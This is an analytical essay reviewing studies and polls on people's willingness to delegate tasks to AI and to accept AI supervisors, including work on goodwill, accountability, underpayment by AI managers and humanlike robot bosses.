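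Managers thought that using an AI would show less care than using a human assistant, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the difference in delegation. Beliefs about control didn't, perhaps because a manager gives up much the same control to any go-between, human or not. Raveendhran and colleagues add that a weak measure could also explain the missing effect, since they wrote the control questions themselves for this study. They conclude that care is a consistent motive, while the importance of control depends on the situation.

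In the last study, 599 managers believed they were about to lead a real online team of six. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask team members for feedback personally or to send an AI assistant. They chose the AI for 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines, and 31% of the sensitive ones, such as bullying. A separate group of managers had said they would be more concerned about both care and control on the sensitive topics, and the difference was much larger for care. Bullying also differs from deadlines in other ways, such as the risk that a mishandled complaint hurts someone or ends in court. The study is therefore good evidence of which topics leaders prefer to handle themselves, but it doesn't establish which motive explains that preference.

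People also show care partly so that others will see them as caring. Raveendhran and colleagues build on role theory, which holds that people behave as their position requires to avoid others' disapproval. The wish to look good can keep people from using AI even when the task doesn't involve caring for anyone. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a longer contract, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less and did the job worse.

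### Preferences that survive a better AI

Few surveys specify that the AI is better than a person. An exception is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 1,397 US adults in March 2026 whom they would rely on to read medical scans "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human".

| Preferred source of information | Share of adults |
|---|---|
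| AI and a human together | 81% |
| A human only | 14% |
| AI only | 3% |

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of how little Americans trust AI. He may be right, but the 81% weren't necessarily giving up accuracy, because respondents were told only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than the two working together. In the breast screening program described earlier, software and radiologists did better together than either did alone.

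Two readers can do better or worse than one, depending on how the hospital combines their answers. Suppose that, of 100 scans showing a tumour, the AI finds 95 and a radiologist finds 85, including 3 of the 5 that the AI misses. If the hospital follows up when either sees a tumour, it catches 98 but also has more false alarms. If it follows up only when both agree, it catches 82, fewer than either would alone. A patient who asks for "both" may get either arrangement, and Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify which.

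The 14% who wanted only a human are more informative, since they turned down a reader presented in the question as more accurate. Some may not have believed it was more accurate. The share was 20% in households with incomes below $50,000 and 8% in those above $200,000. The poll didn't collect reasons, so we can't tell whether these people wanted someone to hold responsible, someone to talk to, or something else.

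A survey of occupations suggests that most resistance to AI gives way when it performs well enough. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley had 2,357 US adults rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an AI that did the job better than people at lower cost. The share of occupations people supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. For a small group that includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected AI however good it was and considered using it wrong in itself. For many other occupations, they had no strong moral objection to automation but still didn't favour it.

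Responsibility probably explains some of the remaining reluctance. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people rated their preference for AI in one of two roles. The average rating was 46.9 for an AI that would check whether others complied with moral standards, and 34.5 for one that would make moral decisions itself. Of those who considered the decision-making role, 52% said that moral decisions need humans because such decisions are emotional, subjective or complex. But this reason too is partly about ability, since a person who thinks an AI can't grasp a complex situation expects it to decide badly.

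People may also cite a principle to justify a dislike they already had. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) distinguishes reasons that weigh costs and benefits from reasons that appeal to a rule, such as "human interaction is better". Rules made up 30% of the reasons people gave about an AI primary school teacher and 22% about an AI lawyer, and people tended to cite rules for the uses they found less acceptable. This is only a correlation, so a parent might oppose an AI teacher because of a rule, or might feel uneasy first and then find a rule that fits.

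### Errors or legitimate values?

Choosing a less accurate option isn't an error if accuracy isn't the person's goal. A knitter who ends up with an uneven sweater hasn't made a mistake, nor has a widow who prefers a friend's clumsy letter to a perfect one from a program. Calling these choices algorithm aversion assumes that only a task's output matters. Still, a preference based on a sound value can lead to a bad choice.

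Keeping a task may not achieve what the person wants from it. A leader might insist on asking about bullying in person to show care, while the bullied employee would find it easier to tell a machine. Raveendhran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people feared judgment less and disclosed more when dealing with technology, but their own studies measured only what leaders wanted. A person who keeps the right to approve an AI's work but approves everything unread has a similar problem, because they remain responsible for work they no longer control.

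The workers who ignored good recommendations while an evaluator watched may have been acting sensibly if evaluators do think less of people who rely on AI, but the employer still gets worse results. Telling these workers how accurate the AI is wouldn't help much. The employer would have to convince them that using it won't count against them.

When someone keeps a task because they enjoy it, it also matters who bears the consequences. The knitter spends her own time and money on her hobby. But suppose a radiologist keeps reading scans alone because she loves the work, and finds 85 tumours in 100 when an AI would have found 95. Her enjoyment is real, but it's a poor reason to miss ten more of her patients' tumours. A patient who knows those figures and still chooses the radiologist is in a different position, because the risk is mostly the patient's own. At work, the employer usually pays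 for the employee's time, so Ines can't decide alone whether to spend an hour on letters that an AI would write just as well.

Preferences may also change with experience. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. Perhaps they had feared a loss that never came, or perhaps the people who cared least about the task were the first to try AI on it. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people for months. Even then, someone who no longer misses writing their own letters may have realized they were mistaken about its value, or may just have got used to the loss.

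A task can often be split so that the AI does the parts where accuracy matters most and a person does the parts that people value for other reasons. A hospital can let the AI read the scan and have the doctor use the time saved to explain the result to the patient and discuss what to do. Ines can ask the AI to find the address, order the flowers and move her afternoon meeting, and then write the note herself.

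## Why people resist an AI in charge

People can keep the tasks they care about when they delegate to an AI, but they have less choice when an AI supervisor decides who does what. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked US adults whether they would be willing "to have a job where your direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Among respondents, 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing.

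Reluctance to have an AI supervisor was similar across generations, from 76% of millennials to 83% of Generation X. People in households with incomes below $50,000 were the most willing, at 20%, compared with 11% to 13% in richer households. They may have had worse human supervisors or be less able to turn down a job.

People are also wary of letting AI make important decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, loan, college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. For each decision, 45% to 54% didn't want AI involved at all. But 34% would let AI assist with hiring if it didn't have the final say. The participants came from an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact percentages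 are less reliable than the large gap between assisting and deciding.

### What hypothetical questions can show

The Quinnipiac poll is a reasonable guide to how people would react to a job advertisement that mentioned an AI supervisor. It's a poorer guide to how they would feel after a month in the job. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, give three reasons why people who only imagine an AI manager may overstate their dislike:

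- they underestimate how well they would adapt;
- they rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative;
- they answer an easier question, such as how they feel about giving up the manager they have now.

The poll question also leaves out the pay, the right to appeal and the human supervisor the AI would replace. Someone with a bullying manager might answer differently if that manager were the alternative.

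Interviews with people who already work under an AI can overstate how willingly people accept one, because those who hated it may have left and those who remain may praise it for fear of losing their jobs. Researchers also usually have no similar group with human managers to compare them with.

Dong and colleagues avoided many of these problems by running an experiment in a real job, with 504 Mechanical Turk workers managed by either an AI or a human. The two groups didn't differ significantly in performance, motivation, commitment or how fairly they thought they were treated. However, people on Mechanical Turk do short tasks for clients they never meet, so they lose less than office workers would when an AI replaces a human manager.

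### Obeying a robot

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland asked people to do a very dull job, changing the extensions of computer files, and randomly assigned them to a human experimenter or to Pepper, a humanoid robot. If someone showed reluctance, for example by stopping for more than ten seconds, the supervisor encouraged them to go on. Most people obeyed in both groups, 75% under the human and 63% under the robot. The 12-point gap could easily be due to chance unless each group had more than about 110 people.

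People also did less work for the robot. They changed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for the human, and averaged 82 seconds per file rather than 23. The 82 seconds can't be typical, because 224 files at that speed would take five hours. A few very slow people probably raised that average, so the 37% drop in the number of files is the better measure.

People were similarly willing to obey in an earlier experiment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a small, childlike robot got 46% of participants to keep renaming files for 80 minutes, even after they had indicated that they wanted to quit. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young suggest in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* that obedience depends on how much authority people think the robot has. In a laboratory, that authority presumably comes from the researchers who put the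 robot in charge, much as a scheduling program's authority comes from the employer. People may obey a robot or a scheduling program without accepting it as a leader.

Weaker obedience to an AI supervisor can be a good thing. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

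### The case for resistance

One argument for why people resist AI leaders has three steps:

1. People accept a leader's authority only if they think the leader is competent, wishes them well and can be held to account.
2. An AI may be competent, but people think that it has no goodwill and that nobody can hold it to account.
3. People therefore don't accept its authority.

Competence, goodwill and accountability each matter for a different reason. If the AI that assigns disputes at Ines's firm is incompetent, she gets cases she can't solve. Goodwill matters when no rule covers a situation, such as when her son is ill and she needs someone to take her cases without being asked twice. Accountability matters when the leader makes a mistake, because someone has to correct it and have a reason not to repeat it.

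The second step is about what people believe, so it could explain resistance even if those beliefs were false. The first step may be too strong, since people might need goodwill from a leader who handles their complaints but not from one who plans their shifts.

### Competence

People seem ready to believe that an AI can organise work. In *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, Gordon (2026) asked 281 US students to imagine working at a marketing firm under a human leader, an AI leader or a human leader who used AI. They rated how effectively that leader would handle a data breach, which called for coordination, and a conflict within the team, which called for support. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

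| Situation | Human leader | AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 4.79 | 4.65 (difference not significant) |
| Conflict in the team | 5.02 | 4.30 |

The descriptions may have caused some of this difference, because they presented the human as caring and the AI as focused on data. Gordon therefore repeated the study with 420 students, replacing the descriptions with only a label for each type of leader. The AI again did about as well as the human on the data breach (4.49 versus 4.60) and worse on the conflict (3.90 versus 4.46).

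Real workers can also respond well to an algorithm that assigns tasks. Olin Blog (2021), from the business school of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a 15-day experiment in 2019 at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers randomly divided 50 workers into two groups. An algorithm gave one group its lists of products to collect, and a person gave the other group its lists. Workers thought the algorithm's assignments were fairer and worked about 16% to 18% more efficiently under it, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. One of the researchers attributes the higher efficiency to the sense of fairness. That is plausible, since a worker who gets a long list from a person may suspect favouritism, but 50 workers is a small sample.

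People also sometimes resist an AI leader because they correctly judge that it leads badly. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers may have information about cases and analysts that the algorithm lacks, such as who has handled a similar polluter before.

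### Goodwill

There is more evidence that people resist an AI in charge because they doubt its goodwill. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2024) reports a survey of 400 Chinese delivery riders and three experiments, which found that people saw AI management as less benevolent than human management. *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (Li and Bitterly, 2025), a summary for managers, describes a study in which 400 US employees imagined delivering food for either an AI or a human regional manager. People trusted the AI less, even though the pay and monitoring were the same.

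The size of this gap depends on the situation. In further studies with more than 1,500 US employees, Li and Bitterly found that people strongly preferred a human manager in a personal crisis, even when the AI did the same things. For routine matters, such as a request for time off, a reliable AI could earn about as much trust as a human. So the first step of the argument is too strong, because people don't always need goodwill from whoever directs them.

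A rival explanation is that people prefer human leaders simply because they are human. *Algorithms, leadership, and morality* (McGuire and De Cremer, 2022) compared reactions to a moral decision by an algorithm, a human leader or a human leader described as humble. People thought the algorithm's decision was less fair, trustworthy and legitimate, and were less willing to accept it. Describing the human as humble made no significant difference, so McGuire and De Cremer concluded that people mainly want the leader to be human, whatever the leader's values. But the study had slightly fewer than 176 participants in three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit of humility. People may also assume that an ordinary manager means well until they learn otherwise, in which case calling the manager humble adds little.

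Li and Bitterly (2022), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, found that people trusted human managers more than algorithmic ones only in supportive workplaces. In abusive workplaces, people distrusted both equally. This suggests that being human does not earn managers more trust when they clearly lack goodwill.

Similarly, people in other studies gave an AI less credit for good leadership but didn't blame it more for bad leadership. In *Less human, less positive?*, Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser asked 153 German workers to imagine that they had spent a year on a project. The workers then learned that a human, an AI system or the two together had decided to continue or end it. The table shows how strongly they reported positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, on a scale from 1 to 5.

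| Who decided | Project continues | Project ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.93 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Human and AI together | 3.64 | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| AI | 3.00 | 2.37 | 0.63 |

Good news from the AI improved people's mood only about a third as much as good news from a human. These averages show that the AI dampened reactions more after good news than after bad news, although the paper at one point describes the reverse. Negative feelings, such as nervousness, didn't differ significantly between the three. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's small advantage after bad news may be due to chance.

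The gap after good news is easier to explain. When a manager decides to continue Ines's project, Ines learns that someone noticed her work and believed in it. If an AI makes the decision, she keeps the project but may feel that nobody noticed her work. Managers seem to understand this, since they prefer to handle sensitive conversations themselves.

Gordon's second study had the same pattern for leaders who explained their decisions and leaders who didn't. Its averages imply these ratings of satisfaction with the leader, out of 7:

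| | Leader explains decisions | Leader doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| AI | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Students were about equally unhappy with a secretive human and a secretive AI. An AI that explained itself did much better than a human who didn't, which suggests that many employees would gain more from an open boss than from a human one.

One result from Gordon doesn't fit the argument about goodwill. Students rated how well dozens of words, including "compassionate", described a human leader, an AI leader or a human leader who used AI, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the three. The students may have been describing what any leader should be like, which would explain why they still thought an AI would be worse at settling a conflict.

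### Accountability

A firm can't punish a program, but it can name a manager who reviews the AI's decisions, hears appeals and takes the blame for mistakes. So whether an AI leader is accountable depends largely on how the firm assigns these responsibilities to people.

Half of the delivery riders worked under an algorithm that assigned orders, imposed fines and ended contracts without any human involvement. The other half used the same kind of app but also had human managers, who met them daily, corrected unfair assignments and helped them challenge penalties. Li and Bitterly found that riders were more likely to trust this joint system when they could see the managers at work, for example when one stepped in publicly after a wrongful penalty.

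Li and Bitterly attribute differences in trust mainly to goodwill, but riders could also hold these managers accountable. A rider who gets a wrongful fine cancelled may value having someone to call more than the manager's kindness. The riders also weren't randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so other differences between their jobs may have affected their trust.

If people reject leaders who can't be held to account, they should object when an AI underpays them. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the video game Minecraft. In three ten-minute rounds, 382 paid players tried to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated each player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

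| Manager | Average pay per round | Sense of fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the first AI | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| First AI, which followed rules set by people | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| Second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The first AI paid workers about 40% less than human managers did, yet they felt no less fairly treated. Under a human manager, a rating below workers' own view of their skill annoyed them, and one above it pleased them. Both reactions were weaker under the first AI, but the usual reactions returned when a human delivered ratings with that AI's advice. Dong and colleagues think people may see less disrespect in a low rating from a machine because they don't believe the machine meant anything by it.

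Workers did react to the second AI, which cut pay by about 60%. It's unclear whether they objected to the size of the cut or to how the AI judged them. They also couldn't talk to one another, so those under an AI had no easy way to learn that others were earning more, though in a real workplace they would probably find out within a week.

Anger helps keep unfair bosses in check, because angry workers complain, work less or quit. If people don't get angry at an AI boss, its lack of accountability may make them put up with bad treatment rather than resist it. The researchers call this "silent exploitation" and recommend auditing AI managers for it. An employer would be wrong to take workers' calm as approval.

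### Prejudice or a reasonable concern?

People sometimes prefer an AI's decisions until they learn where those decisions came from. *AI Leadership* (Stock-Homburg, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 304 and 301 participants, on decisions by generative AI and by human leaders. Participants who were leaders preferred the AI's decisions when they didn't know the source, but favoured human leaders when they did.

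If a reader prefers one plan to another, then finds it badly reasoned after learning that an AI wrote it, the AI label is probably to blame. This looks like prejudice, because the plan's strengths and weaknesses haven't changed.

But choosing a plan is different from choosing a leader. Suppose a firm has to decide whether to close a branch, and an AI writes the better plan. Somebody still has to tell the staff, notice if the plan is failing, and lose their job if it was reckless. A reader can consistently think that the AI wrote the better plan and that a human should be in charge of it. Knowing that an AI wrote the plan may also give the reader a reason to check its figures, since AI sometimes makes them up.

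The participants' own interests may also influence their answers, because a leader who agrees that an AI should lead comes close to agreeing that the firm could manage without them.

Researchers could separate prejudice from concern about accountability by adding a third version, in which a named manager adopts the AI's decision and answers for it. If people accept that version as readily as a purely human decision, their objection was probably about accountability. If they still rate it lower, they probably dislike or distrust the AI's part in it.

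Two existing studies come close to this test. In Gordon's first study, students' trust averaged 5.00 for a human leader, 4.66 for a human who used AI and 4.33 for an AI, so adding a human closed about half of the gap. In the study by Lochner and colleagues, adding a human closed about two-thirds of the gap in positive feelings after good news. Concern about accountability could explain these results, but so could the goodwill a human brings, and neither study separates the two. The remaining gap is harder to explain by accountability, though some people may have doubted that the human was really deciding.

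Disclosure can also affect how well people work. Lochner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tong and colleagues, in which employees who learned that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from human leaders. The first group trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. If the feedback was good, the distrust may have been prejudice. The worry about jobs is more reasonable, because an AI that can judge someone's work may soon be able to do that work.

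Employers could avoid the loss by hiding the AI, but *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* argues that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of respondents wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Workers who perform well under a hidden AI haven't accepted it as a leader, because they don't know it is leading them.

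### When the AI only hands out the work

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people dislike getting their tasks from an AI, as they should if they object to any direction from one. In the study, 196 people each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. The AI had learned which images people tend to classify correctly, and it gave them the ones it predicted a person would classify better than it would.

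One group knew that the AI was choosing their images. A second group didn't know, though the AI chose their images in the same way. A third group got randomly selected images.

| | Knew the AI chose | Didn't know | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

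The two groups whose images the AI chose did better and enjoyed the task more than the third, but mainly because they got images that suit people. Hemmer and colleagues also argue that the AI's choices raised people's confidence, which improved their work. However, they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt more capable because they had just sorted 20 images they found easy.

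The first two groups are the more useful comparison here because they differed only in what they knew. Knowing that an AI had chosen the images made no significant difference to accuracy, satisfaction or confidence. With about 65 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of three or four points in accuracy, but its results show no sign of resistance on the scale of the 80% refusal in the poll.

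Workers may even prefer to have a robot direct their work. MIT News' *Want a happy worker?* describes a 2014 experiment in which teams of two people and a robot did manufacturing tasks under different divisions of control. People preferred to give the robot more autonomy in deciding who did what.

The argument about competence, goodwill and accountability can explain why participants in the image experiment didn't mind having an AI in charge. The AI needed only competence. It made no exceptions for anyone, so goodwill hardly mattered, and there was little to hold it accountable for, since a bad choice meant a participant spent a few seconds on a blurry picture of a boat. The AI also didn't grade participants or set their pay, and the experiment took about ten minutes.

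Nobody called this AI a supervisor, either. The Quinnipiac question also described an AI that assigned tasks, but it gave that AI the title of supervisor and control over people's schedules in a lasting job. To find out how much the title matters, researchers could give two groups the same assignments from the same AI and tell only one group that the AI was their supervisor.

Ines's firm could change the software's title and its powers separately. She might be content with software that divides up the week's disputes but object when a new organisation chart calls it her team leader, even though her work has not changed. If the software also starts to score her letters, she has a better reason to object, because a mistake can now cost her part of her bonus and she needs to know who will correct it.

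## What changes when the AI leader is made humanlike

Suppose Ines's firm gives its office software a name, Nora, a face and a warm voice. The software divides up the disputes and scores everyone's letters exactly as before. Tomas, the head of department, hopes his staff will accept Nora more readily than they accepted a program.

Some evidence supports his hope. *Talking body* summarises two meta-analyses. One covered 78 studies with about 6,000 people and found that human features moderately improved people's reactions to robots, including their trust. The other covered 108 samples with about 11,000 people and also found more trust, across robots, chatbots and other AI that provide services. In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, the management researcher Kai Chi Yam describes a survey at a Japanese hotel staffed by robots. Guests who thought of the robots as more human were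 more satisfied with their stay and more forgiving of mistakes.

But the features that make a hotel robot pleasant when it carries people's luggage might make Nora harder to bear, because Nora judges people's work.

### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Mind perception theory holds that people judge other minds on two dimensions. Perceived agency is how much they think an entity can plan and act on intentions. Perceived experience is how much they think it can feel things such as pain or happiness. Most people would rate a baby high on perceived experience but low on perceived agency. The theory describes people's beliefs, so the same robot may seem to have more of a mind to one person than to another.

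People tend to think that robots have some agency but very little experience, and they seem to think much the same of AI supervisors. In one of the experiments in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024), people rated an AI supervisor's agency at 5.4 and a human's at 6.0. They rated the AI's experience at 3.1 and the human's at 5.8.

The two dimensions matter for different reasons. People hold an entity responsible for what it does if they think it has agency, and want to protect it from harm if they think it can feel. The hotel guests were more forgiving of robots that seemed to have feelings. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, argue that a robot supervisor's agency matters more when it criticises someone, and that human features can then backfire:

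1. A face, a name and a human voice raise the robot's perceived agency.
2. If a robot seems able to act on intentions, people are more likely to think that it means its harsh feedback to hurt, and so to see the feedback as abuse.
3. People who feel abused retaliate.

They illustrate the second step with a crowded subway. Someone who steps on your toe by accident hurts you as much as someone who does it on purpose, but you would resent only the second person. Similarly, a low score from a plain program may seem like a fact, while the same score from Nora may seem like a put-down.

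### Paul and Robot 17,541

Yam and colleagues tested this argument on 179 students at a large university in Asia. They told the students they would compete with a rival university at making decisions about football. Each student sat next to a supposed fellow student who was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter then left the room and a robot took charge.

All the students first rated how far robots can think, plan, remember and communicate. Half then met "Paul", a robot with an animated face and an American man's voice. The other half met "Robot 17,541", the same machine with a blank screen and a mechanical voice.

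The students then took a quiz on obscure football rules, and the robot told each of them that their score was well below average and "very bad". After a second task, it added, "Less than 3% of all participants did so poorly on both tasks." Every student got this feedback, however well they had done. Afterwards they rated how abusive the robot had been and could turn a knob, numbered 1 to 7, to divert power away from it. The researchers told them that at 7 the robot would fall into a kind of coma.

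In a second study, 164 students watched the robot criticise their partner instead.

| | Robot criticised the student | Robot criticised the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency of robots after meeting Paul | 5.41 | 5.46 |
| Perceived agency of robots after meeting Robot 17,541 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
| Correlation between human features and perceived abuse | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Correlation between human features and retaliation | 0.01 | 0.07 |
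| Correlation between perceived agency and perceived abuse | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Correlation between perceived abuse and retaliation | 0.34 | 0.28 |

As the first step of the argument predicts, meeting Paul raised perceived agency, by 0.43 standard deviations in the first study and 0.37 in the second. But human features don't always have this effect. Yam and colleagues list earlier experiments in which such features raised perceived experience but not agency, raised both, or raised neither. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that the effect of a chatbot's design on how humanlike it seemed varied between countries.

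But students who met Paul didn't retaliate noticeably more. Judging from the correlations, they turned the knob about 0.03 points further than the others in the first study and about 0.24 points further in the second, neither a significant difference. Each study could have missed a difference of half a point. According to the paper's subtitle, workers "are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human". It would be more accurate to say that students who credited robots with more agency were more spiteful, whichever robot they met.

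### A path without an overall effect

Yam and colleagues base their argument on an indirect path from human features to retaliation. In the first study, meeting Paul raised perceived agency by about half a point. Their results imply that each extra point of agency went with about a third of a point more perceived abuse, and each extra point of abuse with about half a point more retaliation on the knob. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. In the second study, the effect was 0.04. Both effects are statistically significant but tiny.

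An indirect path can exist without an overall effect if something else cancels it out. For example, Paul's face and voice may have made the robot seem more likeable as well as more deliberate. But random assignment supports only the first link in the path, because the researchers didn't control how much agency each student saw in robots. Students who saw more may have differed in other ways that made them report more abuse.

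Some students' tendency to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, whether it is "robots can think" or "this robot ridiculed me", might be part of the explanation but probably isn't all of it. If it were, students who agreed that robots can feel should also have reported more abuse, and they hardly did (correlations of 0.11 and −0.05). The insult itself can't have raised their ratings of agency, because they gave those ratings before the robot criticised anyone.

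A pilot study that Yam and colleagues describe in a footnote better supports the second step. In it, 296 people received criticism by video from a man, a humanlike robot or a plain robot. They rated the humanlike robot as significantly more abusive than the plain one (4.13 versus 3.68) and about as abusive as the man (4.37). They also rated the humanlike robot 1.2 points higher in agency than the plain one, a larger difference than the earlier half a point. If each point of agency adds a third of a point of perceived abuse, as in the first laboratory study, the humanlike robot should have seemed about 0.4 points more abusive, close to the 0.45 that the pilot found. However, people rated agency after the criticism in the pilot, so feeling insulted may have changed their ratings.

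The pilot had no knob, so it doesn't show whether people would have retaliated. The knob is also a doubtful measure of spite, because the instructions began by mentioning that a fully functioning robot uses a lot of electricity, and some students may have turned it down to save power. Nobody received praise in either laboratory study. If praised students had turned the knob just as far, the average setting of nearly 4 would have had little to do with revenge.

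Students also risked nothing by retaliating. Yam and colleagues note that employees in two field studies reported much less retaliation against abusive human bosses (1.8 and 1.6 on a seven-point scale). An employee who takes revenge on a boss may get fired, and an employee who sabotages Nora probably would too.

### When the AI asks for a favour

People may be more likely to agree to an AI leader's request if the AI is humanlike. Xu and colleagues asked 330 people to imagine being junior employees whose supervisor recommended volunteering 416 hours a year at a children's home. The supervisor was a human for some participants, an AI called Archie for others, and "Algorithm CyBer" for the rest. Archie's description was in the first person and began "Hi! I'm Archie", while CyBer's was similar but in the third person.

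Before and after the recommendation, people said how many hours they would volunteer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommended number, with the formula Logg and colleagues used for advice about a person's weight. People moved 72% of the way for the human, 62% for Archie and 42% for CyBer. Someone who had planned to give 100 hours would therefore offer about 328 for the human, 296 for Archie and 233 for CyBer. A name and a few sentences in the first person made a large difference, though nobody actually had to volunteer.

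Xu and colleagues think that people follow moral advice partly because they worry about what their supervisor will think of them, and that they worry less when the supervisor is an AI. They tested this in another experiment, where the supervisor recommended donating 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to earthquake victims. When people read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, they moved further towards the recommended amount for a human than for an AI (72% versus 50%). When they read that the donation wouldn't count, there was no significant difference between the human and the AI.

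If this explanation also applies to Archie, people complied more because they felt that someone was judging them. That is a form of pressure, and they may not have accepted Archie as a leader. In a pilot study, people didn't find similar requests coercive, but 416 hours is eight hours every weekend for a year. Employers could also misuse the effect. People are less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, and a human manner might weaken that resistance. Xu and colleagues tested only good causes, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

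### Closer to a human boss

Yam and colleagues' pilot and the Archie experiment are especially useful because each compared a human, a humanlike AI and a plain AI.

| | Human | Humanlike AI | Plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived abuse after criticism (out of 7) | 4.37 | 4.13 | 3.68 |
| Movement towards moral advice | 72% | 62% | 42% |

In both cases, human features closed about two-thirds of the gap between the plain AI and the human. The similarity in these results is probably a coincidence, since one experiment used videos of robots and the other used only text. But together the experiments suggest that human features make people respond to an AI leader more as they would to a human one. That can help or hurt, depending on whether people would respond well to a human in the same situation.

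On this view, the same features could help when Nora delivers good news but hurt when it delivers criticism. In the study by Lochner and colleagues, good news improved people's mood less when it came from an AI, and a face might reduce that difference. Yam and colleagues didn't test this, since their robots only criticised.

Reactions to criticism are harder to predict because its source affects shame and anger differently. *Shame or Anger?* found that people felt less shame after negative feedback from an AI than after the same kind of feedback from a human leader (2.88 versus 3.57), but slightly more anger (2.25 versus 2.05). If human features move reactions closer to those for a human leader, Nora's face should make Ines more ashamed of a low score and slightly less angry about it.

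The result for anger fits poorly with the argument about agency, since an insult that seems intended should make people angrier. Perhaps people were angry at the company for leaving such a judgement to a machine, rather than at the machine. In that case, giving the machine a face would not calm them.

### Faces, gender and awards

A human name or face usually suggests a gender, and people may apply their stereotypes about men and women to the AI. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 US adults into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. Each team had a fictional manager, described as either human or AI and as male, female or neither. One member of each team received an extra £0.50, supposedly because the manager had judged them the best player, but a computer had chosen them at random.

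People rated their manager higher if they won the award and lower if they didn't. Ratings of female AI managers fell the most among people who missed out, while ratings of male managers, human or AI, rose the most among people who won. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because only about 30 men on average missed out under each of the six kinds of manager, and the researchers compared many groups on four ratings.

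A larger follow-up didn't find the same bias. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran a similar game with only AI managers. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager, which used "she", "he" or no pronoun and made the manager sound either very competent or rather hesitant. The pronoun made no significant difference to any of the six ratings. Describing the manager as competent did affect the ratings, mainly among people who hadn't won. They thought a competent AI was fairer, more trustworthy and a better leader than a hesitant one that had also told them they hadn't won.

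In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw their manager's face but no description. To create the faces, the researchers asked other people which of two blurry images looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and averaged the images they chose. People who thought their manager's face looked feminine rated the manager as more competent and trustworthy than people who thought it looked masculine did. This difference is the opposite of the bias in the earlier study, and it appeared mainly among people who had won the award. How competent the face looked made little difference.

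Han and colleagues conclude that a face shifts people's attention from competence to gender. That may be right, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the face. Competence might have mattered less in the second experiment because a competent-looking face is a much less clear sign of it than a written statement that a manager solves problems well. A fairer test would show some people the description alone and others the same description with a face. The researchers also sorted the faces by how feminine each participant thought they looked, and people who already liked a face may have been more inclined to see it as feminine.

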